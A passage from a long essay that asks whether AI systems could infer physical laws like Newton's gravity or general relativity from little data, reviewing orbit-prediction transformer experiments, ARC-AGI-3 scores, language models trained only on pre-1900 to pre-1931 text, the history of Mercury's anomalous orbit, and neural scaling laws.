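titotal replied that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, and that someone simulating a falling apple would use neither theory and just program a constant acceleration. The reader answered that this confuses a short statement of a law with a quick way of calculating its consequences. Physicists judge a theory's elegance by the statement, even when nobody can solve its equations in general.

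The reader is right about that distinction, but it doesn't settle which theory is shorter. Each symbol in Einstein's equation abbreviates a good deal of geometry. How short the equation is depends on whether the language already contains that geometry, just as the length of a program depends on the reference computer. Even if general relativity were shorter, it would only rank higher on the list, and the film would still provide no evidence for it over Newton's theory.

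A stronger defence relies on what the picture contains instead of how things in it move. Another reader argued that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain apples or grass, because living things depend on chemistry, which depends on other physics. A reasoner that could work out which simple laws lead to apples would therefore have evidence against a purely Newtonian world from a single frame. When titotal pointed to the computer graphics, the reader replied that the programs behind them are much more complicated than the laws of physics.

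This would be real evidence, but the laws of physics alone don't produce a picture. A full hypothesis must also specify where in the universe the camera is and how it turns light into numbers, and nobody knows whether the laws plus these details would be shorter than a graphics program. The evidence would also favour quantum mechanics much more directly than general relativity, since atoms hold together without curved spacetime. To collect it, an agent would have to calculate which worlds each set of laws produces. Yudkowsky imagines doing this with infinite computing power, which no bounded agent has.

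More modest inferences are also difficult. A reader of the original story listed things that a film of a falling rock might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and the composition of the light source. Another replied that the film might be too coarse to show air resistance, and that storing colours as amounts of red, green and blue discards the detailed spectrum. A viewer who doesn't know the rock's size or the camera's frame rate can't even express its acceleration in metres and seconds.

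Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Speed* offers a historical defence, arguing that Einstein found general relativity by working out what kind of new law would fit the pattern of the laws physicists already had, rather than by inferring it from the motions of the planets. This is a good reason to think that a strong reasoner can need surprisingly little *new* data. But those existing laws summarised many experiments, including decades of work on electricity and magnetism, and the viewer of three frames has none of that evidence.

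### Inference takes steps

In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a pseudonymous computer scientist argues that even if the frames contained enough information, no superintelligence would infer gravity from them. The reason is again that data can determine an answer without providing a fast way to find it. For example, a map and a list of cities determine the shortest route through all of them, but with a couple of hundred cities, trying every route would take longer than the universe is likely to last.

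According to the computer scientist, learning has to happen in order because each conclusion builds on earlier ones. Nobody learns to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply. A learner that seems to skip steps is reusing results it already has, like a child who has memorised the multiplication table. GPT-2, a language model, could identify images reasonably well with most of its parameters unchanged, presumably because some structures it had learned from text were also useful for pictures. A helpful inductive bias is also stored knowledge, which must come from evolution, a designer or earlier learning. On this view, a superintelligence that starts with no knowledge is impossible, and training one from scratch is bound to be slow.

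The argument shows that some minimum number of steps exists, as it does for any calculation, but not what that minimum is. The computer scientist admits in a footnote that the time needed to discover gravity might grow only in proportion to the amount of data. The size of the minimum matters because, at a billion steps per second, a trillion steps in a row take 17 minutes, while a billion billion take 32 years. When asked how slow "slow" was, the computer scientist replied that there was probably no rigorous answer.

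The example of the cities also shows that counting the steps of an obvious method can be misleading. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, using a method that rules out most routes without examining them.

Readers raised two further difficulties. The first was that AlphaZero could go from the bare rules of chess to superhuman play in an afternoon. It needed millions of games against itself, which fits the claim that learning takes many steps, but a computer got through them quickly. The second was that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much knowledge evolution can pass on through genes. The computer scientist was surprised by this figure and accepted that smaller learning systems than expected might be possible, but noted that turning DNA into a person takes a lot of further processing.

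The point about stored knowledge applies more directly to real AI systems, which don't start from nothing. One reader took the three frames to be a theoretical ideal and noted that an AI needn't come close to it because so much text and video is available online. titotal agrees that no real system would be as constrained as the one in the thought experiment. But if a model is trained on physics textbooks that cover general relativity, its ability to state the theory doesn't show that it could have inferred it. For this reason, some researchers now train models only on texts written before a discovery.

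## Experiments on whether trained models find the law behind their data

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits well would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained it only on orbits, so it couldn't repeat the law from a physics textbook. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explains falling apples and the tides.

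### A transformer trained on orbits

They used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. They trained it on data from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. It learned to predict each planet's next position from all the earlier positions, at intervals of a week or six months. To treat positions like words, they divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own symbol.

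The predictions for new solar systems were very accurate. Compared with a rule that repeats the planet's last position, their average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers then tested directly for Newton's law, which says that the force between a star of mass *m*₁ and a planet of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². They *fine-tuned* the transformer, or trained it a little further on a new task, to predict forces. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

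Next, they fine-tuned it on the sizes of forces in thousands of simulated systems. They looked for the law behind its predictions with *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in another to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁), and three didn't include distance. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, did no better.

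A planet's orbit gives almost no information about its mass, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path. But the fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system, and either one was enough to calculate the planet's other forces with the inverse-square law. The researchers also tried a very simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

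Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This seems too strong, since symbolic regression returns a formula even for numbers with no simple pattern. The five formulas are good evidence that the force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but only weak evidence that they followed a different law.

### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. They started from the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that every learner favours some functions over others. The probe shows which functions a trained model favours when a few examples fit more than one function. They make up many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the world, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and compare the copies' answers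 on new inputs.

The simplest version has finitely many states and yes-or-no labels. The board game Othello is an example, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The first measure is how consistently the copies give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The second is how often they give different answers for sequences that lead to different states. A model that always answered yes would be perfect on the first measure and fail completely on the second. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

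Orbits have continuous states, so for them the researchers compared the transformer with an ideal learner that sees the true masses, positions and velocities. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on 100 examples each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

They also applied the probe to Othello and to a "lattice", a line of positions along which a walker steps left or right or stays put. They trained networks of five designs to predict the next move, and more than 99 percent of their top predictions were legal in both games. The table shows the probe scores for three of the designs. An LSTM and a Mamba network update a running memory as they process a sequence, whereas a transformer can use every earlier move directly.

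| Network | Lattice: same state | Lattice: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The lattice scores are for a line of five positions, and shorter lines gave higher scores. On Othello, training on 20 million games left the transformer no better on the first measure and clearly worse on the second. But the same training helped greatly with new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, its accuracy was 96 percent with the earlier training and 75 percent without it. The transformer had therefore learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

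Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on three new tasks of this kind, but they give the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, five trained on moves and five untrained, the correlations are the same size but negative for every task, meaning that networks with higher combined probe scores tended to be less accurate. The Othello scores are therefore doubtful evidence about how well a network understands the game.

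The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the right moves. Predicting the next move doesn't require a network to distinguish boards that allow the same moves. The theorem that capable agents contain world models doesn't apply here, because it covers agents that pursue many goals, and these networks only predict.

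The researchers also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included plenty of physics. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models predicted most of the other values poorly. In the published example, the force times the squared distance is 0.0212 at both positions where the force is shown. Someone who noticed this could calculate the force at the last position, about 3.2 × 10^−5. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they didn't recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

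### Three changes to the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit transformer's failure to its design, starting with the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random before training. Neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

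To see how well the model had learned this, Liu and colleagues took the trained version that Vafa's group had released and looked for the linear formula that best converts a bin's 768 numbers into its true position. The best formula had an R² of about 0.86, meaning that it explained about 86% of the variation in position. On a map this inaccurate, points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. The force of gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately from such a map.

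In smaller experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, 1 − R² grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. By these figures, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

The first change was to remove the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because each prediction becomes an input for the next, so small errors grow. Bins limit this growth by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions. Without them, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

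The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data tested.

The network now predicted well, but by fitting ellipses. The third change shortened its *context*, the number of past positions it can use. Liu and colleagues searched the network's internal activity for linear formulas that give the force on the planet or the shape of its ellipse. The table shows the R² of the best formulas.

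| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A standard approximation for small time steps explains why two positions lead to forces:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path, and the acceleration in it is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position from that. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a network given only two has to learn how the acceleration depends on where the planet is.

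### What the three changes do and don't prove

The three changes include nothing about gravity and would suit many other physical systems. These modest biases were enough to turn a network that fits ellipses into one that represents forces. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not a general limit on what transformers can learn.

But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. A researcher who didn't know the law would probably have chosen whichever context length gave the best predictions. In these experiments, long contexts did, because an ellipse fitted to many points averages out the noise. The researcher would then have ended up with a model that fits ellipses instead of one that uses Newton's law.

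Two positions were also enough only because every star in the new simulations had the same mass. In the original data the star's mass varied tenfold, and a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls. Liu and colleagues point out that their method finds a force only if someone knows to look for one, and that the network never produces an equation.

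Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' attraction to one another and calculated each orbit from Kepler's equation for motion along an ellipse. Kepler's description and Newton's law predict the same positions for such orbits, so the data can't favour Newton's law over Kepler's description. Newton could also draw on falling bodies, the Moon and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. A single law of force might help a network that had to predict all of these, but it doesn't help one trained only on undisturbed orbits.

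This explains why the network didn't learn about forces, but it doesn't fully explain the poor probe results. Predicting a planet's motion from ellipses still requires knowing its position and speed, and the transformer also generalised badly on simple functions of those quantities. Its faulty map of positions is a likely reason.

### Working out the rules of an unknown game

The orbit transformer needed millions of examples and could not act. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent infers rules by acting, with very little experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. Its turn-based games have no instructions and no stated goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent has to explore, build a model that predicts the effects of its actions, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

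The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The standard for each game is the second-best of ten people who played it for the first time. On each level, the agent's score is

(human's number of actions / agent's number of actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Only actions that change the game count, so the agent can calculate as much as it likes between them. In effect, the test measures how few experiments an agent needs when computation is cheap.

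People solved all 135 games, while the four leading models tested at launch scored between 0 and 0.37 percent. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a mid-year commentary, Alberto gives the next few scores and remarks that the test would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. The table lists the models roughly in order of release.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
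| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |

The November scores on the standard setup come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the team Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, using a system that can run offline.

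### Where the improvement came from

Much of the early shortfall came from a lack of memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts, the same model's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software around the model for a similar jump in GPT-6 Astra's score, but this software contains no information about the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out.

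With software written for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all users, provided that the settings and costs are reported clearly, but rules out anything built for the test.

An agent that thinks longer before each move can also learn more from what it has already seen, and so need fewer experiments. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum. The total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

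ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan ahead. This is a world model in the strict sense, and people can read it directly. ARC Prize also reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, though Constantin notes that ARC Prize revised five of its figures after the launch.

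Practice on similar games may explain another part of the rise. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and could have trained it on puzzles of the same kind. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give this suspicion some support, because Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have relied on its expectations about such games. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

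By November 2026, language models had shown that they could infer the rules of games of this kind from a few interactions, although their scores in March could easily have been taken as proof that they couldn't. The low scores applied to particular models with the memory and training they had at the time, and all three changed within months. Citing a failed test as evidence of a permanent limit now requires an argument that more memory, more computation or better training wouldn't fix the failure.

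The games are still a favourable case for fast learning. Their designers used only basic concepts that everyone shares and checked that people could solve the games, so the true rules are short and of a kind that both people and models find natural. The laws of nature are not guaranteed to be like this. An agent in a game can also try out an action immediately, while many experiments on nature take far longer.

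### An equation that no model recovered

One recent result looks closer to discovering a law from data. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

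In the remaining problem, an agent sees a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it. The equation may contain only first derivatives, may not mention time explicitly, and may have at most five terms, whose coefficients must be "round numbers" between −1000 and 1000. None of the five AI agents in the study solved it. The problem reverses the usual task in the collection, which is to derive a consequence from a theory.

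Ambiguity probably explains part of the failure. The same curve can satisfy more than one equation. For example, the exponential curve *y* = e^*t* satisfies both *y*′ = *y* and (*y*′)² = *y*², and both equations meet the stated conditions. "Round numbers" could mean whole numbers or multiples of ten. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt", and that the person who set the problem had information the agents lacked. They kept the problem because researchers also face imprecise data and sometimes have to bend the rules to make sense of them.

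But ambiguity can't fully explain the agents' failure if any matching equation counts as correct, since having more correct answers should make one easier to find. Chandra and colleagues expect that people could construct more inverse problems that agents fail. Testing this would require a set of precisely worded problems and a grader that accepts every equation that fits the data. A single loosely worded problem is very weak evidence that models can't infer equations from data.

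The 49 successes are also limited evidence about discovery, because most of the problems extend a published result with known techniques. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 even without web access. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

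## Experiments with models that know only the science of the past

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of discovery that a model couldn't pass from memory. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that a system able to do this would be AGI (artificial general intelligence). According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test defines superintelligence instead, because Einstein was so exceptional.

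### What a cut-off date hides

A benchmark of unpublished problems, like the 50 in theoretical physics that GPT-6 Astra nearly completed, keeps the answers out of a model's training data but not the methods for finding them. The people who set the problems also knew that each one had a solution. Training a model only on data from before a cut-off date excludes everything people worked out later, including the knowledge that there was something to find. Researchers can then check the model's answers against later science.

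Disguising known discoveries would be much cheaper. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms. But an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that this wouldn't work for relativity. A 20-billion-parameter model was given pairs of rival theories and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing picture. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent with invented ones, which is no better than guessing. But it still picked relativity every time, because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) identifies the theory even when the symbols are renamed.

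### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. It has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. Hla described to the model observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that later helped Einstein toward general relativity.

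The model mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of Philip Ball's *Nature* feature on these experiments. It usually imitated the phrasing of old physics books without relating the observations to one another. Its best answer, about the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses.

This sounds like Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets of energy, but it leaves out that a packet's energy depends on the light's colour, which is what explains the effect. The physicist George Stokes had proposed in the 1890s that X-rays are a succession of independent pulses, and the model may have applied his description to a different phenomenon.

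### Two larger models

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

To test how well talkie could anticipate later events, researchers calculated how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of that rise probably comes from unfamiliar words and style, so the test is a poor measure of how well the model predicts new ideas.

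The researchers also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They showed it a few short Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It did far worse than models trained on the web, and its correct solutions were all either single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, it saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This was a small inference, but it concerned a subject absent from the model's training. Performance improved slowly with model size.

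*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, June 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, whose cut-off is much closer to the one Hassabis suggested. The paper, which lists Hla's model as GPT-1900, compared TypewriterLM with the other two models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
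| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

A model that can only guess at the harder school questions was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, so its failure is almost no help in judging whether the physics of 1900 contained enough evidence for the theory. The modern model is about as small as Hla's but scores higher, so size isn't the only problem. Some of its advantage may come from the modern wording of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in older English, Machina Mirabilis and TypewriterLM improved and the modern models got worse.

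Old text is also poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of scanned pages learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. They planned to train a model about as capable as GPT-3 by the summer of 2026, and estimated that enough old text exists to train one that matches the original ChatGPT. The results reported so far come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

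### Leaks from the future

talkie knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and it also knew some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks have ordinary causes. Libraries record wrong dates, and later editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's answers, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running publication that the library had dated by its first year. Modern transcription software causes another problem by inventing modern facts as it reads the scans.

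Training a model to hold a conversation exposes it to more modern influence. Hla's model learned from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Claude graded talkie's answers during training, and an early version of talkie afterward wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM only on replies built from the words of a particular old passage, plus common words such as "the".

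Luo and colleagues asked all these models about events after their cut-off dates, and no model correctly described and dated more than 0.1 percent of them. This is reassuring for historians, but less so for a test about one theory, because a single misdated physics textbook could spoil the test. If a model did produce general relativity, researchers would have to search its training text for every later mention of the theory before believing the result.

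### Whether Einstein had an error to learn from

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that better models of this kind would still fail. A learning system improves by reducing the difference between its predictions and its observations, and Newton's theory left almost no difference to reduce. Astronomers attributed the only known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to Vulcan, an unseen planet proposed by Le Verrier. Zahavy concludes that such a system would have kept Newton's theory and perhaps added the planet.

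Einstein started from a thought he had in 1907, that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity. He then imagined a physicist in an accelerating elevator, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy thinks this step required a sense of what falling feels like, which language models lack. But he accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest.

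Zahavy is right that the anomaly was small. The extra 43 arcseconds per century are about one part in 12 million of the angle Mercury travels in that time. After a century, this puts the planet about 12,000 kilometres from where Newton's theory places it. The orbit transformer's bins were more than 150 times wider than that, so the difference would almost never have put Mercury in a different bin.

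But a small discrepancy can still be strong evidence. By the 1890s, astronomers knew the size of the anomaly to within about two arcseconds, so it was about twenty times larger than the uncertainty. If the measurement errors were random, an anomaly that large provides more than 100 bits of evidence against Newton's theory without Vulcan.

However, Newton's theory was easy to adjust. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the anomaly would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Writing down that extra number takes roughly ten bits and explains away more than 100. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that general relativity produces the 43 arcseconds with nothing adjusted to fit. But on Mercury alone, this saves only those ten bits over Hall's version. So Zahavy's conclusion holds for a learner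 that has only orbital data.

Physicists had other evidence that involved no prediction error. An object's mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls on it and how hard it is to accelerate. In Newton's theory these could have been two different quantities, yet experiments had shown them to agree to about one part in a billion. If they could have differed by any amount up to their own size, such close agreement would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence. A theory that requires them to be equal therefore gains about 30 bits over one that leaves them free. Most physicists assumed the equality, which adds very little to the length of the theory, and Einstein was unusual in asking for a reason.

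Physicists also knew of a contradiction between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 and which allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy agrees that this conflict motivated Einstein and that an AI might detect it much as it finds a bug in a program, but argues that resolving it is a different problem. The conflict still weakens the argument from missing errors, because physicists were writing about it well before 1911, and a language model could read about it without having to notice anything odd in the planets' positions.

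The contradiction between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity didn't by itself determine which theory should replace Newton's. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström found a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity but different from general relativity, and in 1913 Einstein published a draft theory that was wrong. These two theories and general relativity predict different orbits for Mercury, so observations of the planet can distinguish among them.

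| Theory | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit per century |
| --- | --- |
| Newton, without Vulcan | 0 arcseconds |
| Nordström | −7 |
| Einstein's draft of 1913 | 18 |
| General relativity | 43 |

By the summer of 1915, Einstein knew that his draft theory of gravity predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it. This error helped end a search that he had begun for other reasons.

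Einstein's delay came more from mistakes in reasoning than from a lack of data. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations very close to the final ones but rejected them, wrongly believing that they failed to give Newton's law when gravity is weak. Recovering from this mistake took about two years and required no new observations. A reasoner that made fewer mistakes, or checked its work faster, could have saved much of that time.

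### Other routes to a new theory

Critics have also questioned whether the jump requires a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as a force carried by a particle. His derivation shows that the theory can be reached without imagining falling. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911, so the derivation doesn't show that a model limited to the science of that year could have followed the same route.

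Balani and Panda give the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. They argue that Planck had no relevant data to compress and was responding to an absurd consequence of classical physics, that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. In their view, language models can't arrive at an idea this way because being wrong has no physical consequences for them.

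The history of quantum theory doesn't fit this well, because the theory began with the kind of error signal that Zahavy says Einstein lacked. In October 1900, Planck found his formula by fitting new measurements of infrared radiation that the accepted formula got wrong. He worked out the fixed amounts of energy that would explain it only afterwards. It also isn't clear why an error has to cause physical harm, since a program can reject a theory that fails a test without being harmed.

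### What a pass or a fail would show

The year 1911 is a strange choice for testing Zahavy's claim, because in 1907 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. In June 1911 he used it to predict that starlight passing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct value. Training on all the physics of the time would give a model the step that Zahavy thinks it can't take, so a fair test would use only texts from before 1907. The existing models have the opposite problem of too little physics in their training text. That text is almost all in English, while Einstein wrote in German, and Royal Society papers make up only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's training text.

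The people who write the prompts also know what physicists later discovered. In 1900 the photoelectric effect was one of many unexplained observations, so singling it out in a prompt already does part of Einstein's work. Describing the elevator thought experiment gives away even more. Many physicists think choosing the question is the hard part. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju's view that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to pick a question worth studying. John Sous of Yale, in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says interesting physics starts with something confusing.

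A pass would therefore mean most if the model received no hints and gave the theory as its best answer. If it produced thousands of theories, including general relativity, the choice would be left to a grader who already knew which was right. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, and finds that even there they can't be fully separated from a model's false inventions. Asking for numerical predictions would make the grading stricter. A model that predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by about 0.87 arcseconds has only matched Einstein's 1911 theory (his figure of 0.83 was slightly off), while one that predicts 1.75 has also found the curvature of space.

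If a model without leaks passed, this would show that the texts of its time contained enough to suggest the theory, and that a machine could find it without doing any experiments. It would still be only one case, chosen because the bold idea turned out to be right. Using many cut-off dates would help. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cut-off for every year from 2000 to 2024, built mainly for financial forecasting. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) similarly generates research questions from papers up to a fixed date and scores them by what the field did in the next five years.

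A failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because the model may have been too small or have read too little physics. The modern twin, a model of the same size trained on today's text, provides a partial check. If the twin can't solve new problems of comparable difficulty, the old model's failure is not evidence about what people knew in 1911.

Even a model that wrote down the equations of general relativity in 1911 would have had to wait for some of the evidence. It could have checked its prediction for Mercury's orbit against existing records at once, but measuring the bending of starlight required a total eclipse. Rain ruined an attempt in Brazil in 1912, war stopped another in Crimea in 1914, and astronomers got the photographs they needed in 1919.

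## Measurements of how learning improves with more data and computation

The models trained on old texts may have failed at physics because they were too small or had too little training data. Researchers estimate how much a larger model or more text would help by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a curve to the results.

The curve usually describes the *loss*, which is the logarithmic loss used earlier to compare forecasters, averaged over the tokens of a text. Researchers often measure it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A *scaling law* is a formula such as

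loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. Researchers choose the other five numbers to fit their measurements. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however well the model learns. For example, someone predicting a coin that they know lands heads three times in four still has an average loss of 0.81 bits per toss. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*. If β is 0.28, each doubling of the data shrinks the last term by about 18 percent.

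### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models followed power laws over a wide range of sizes. Their fits implied that a developer with ten times more computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their law, called Chinchilla after the model they built to demonstrate it, has the form given above, while Kaplan's had no irreducible term. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving this term out can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

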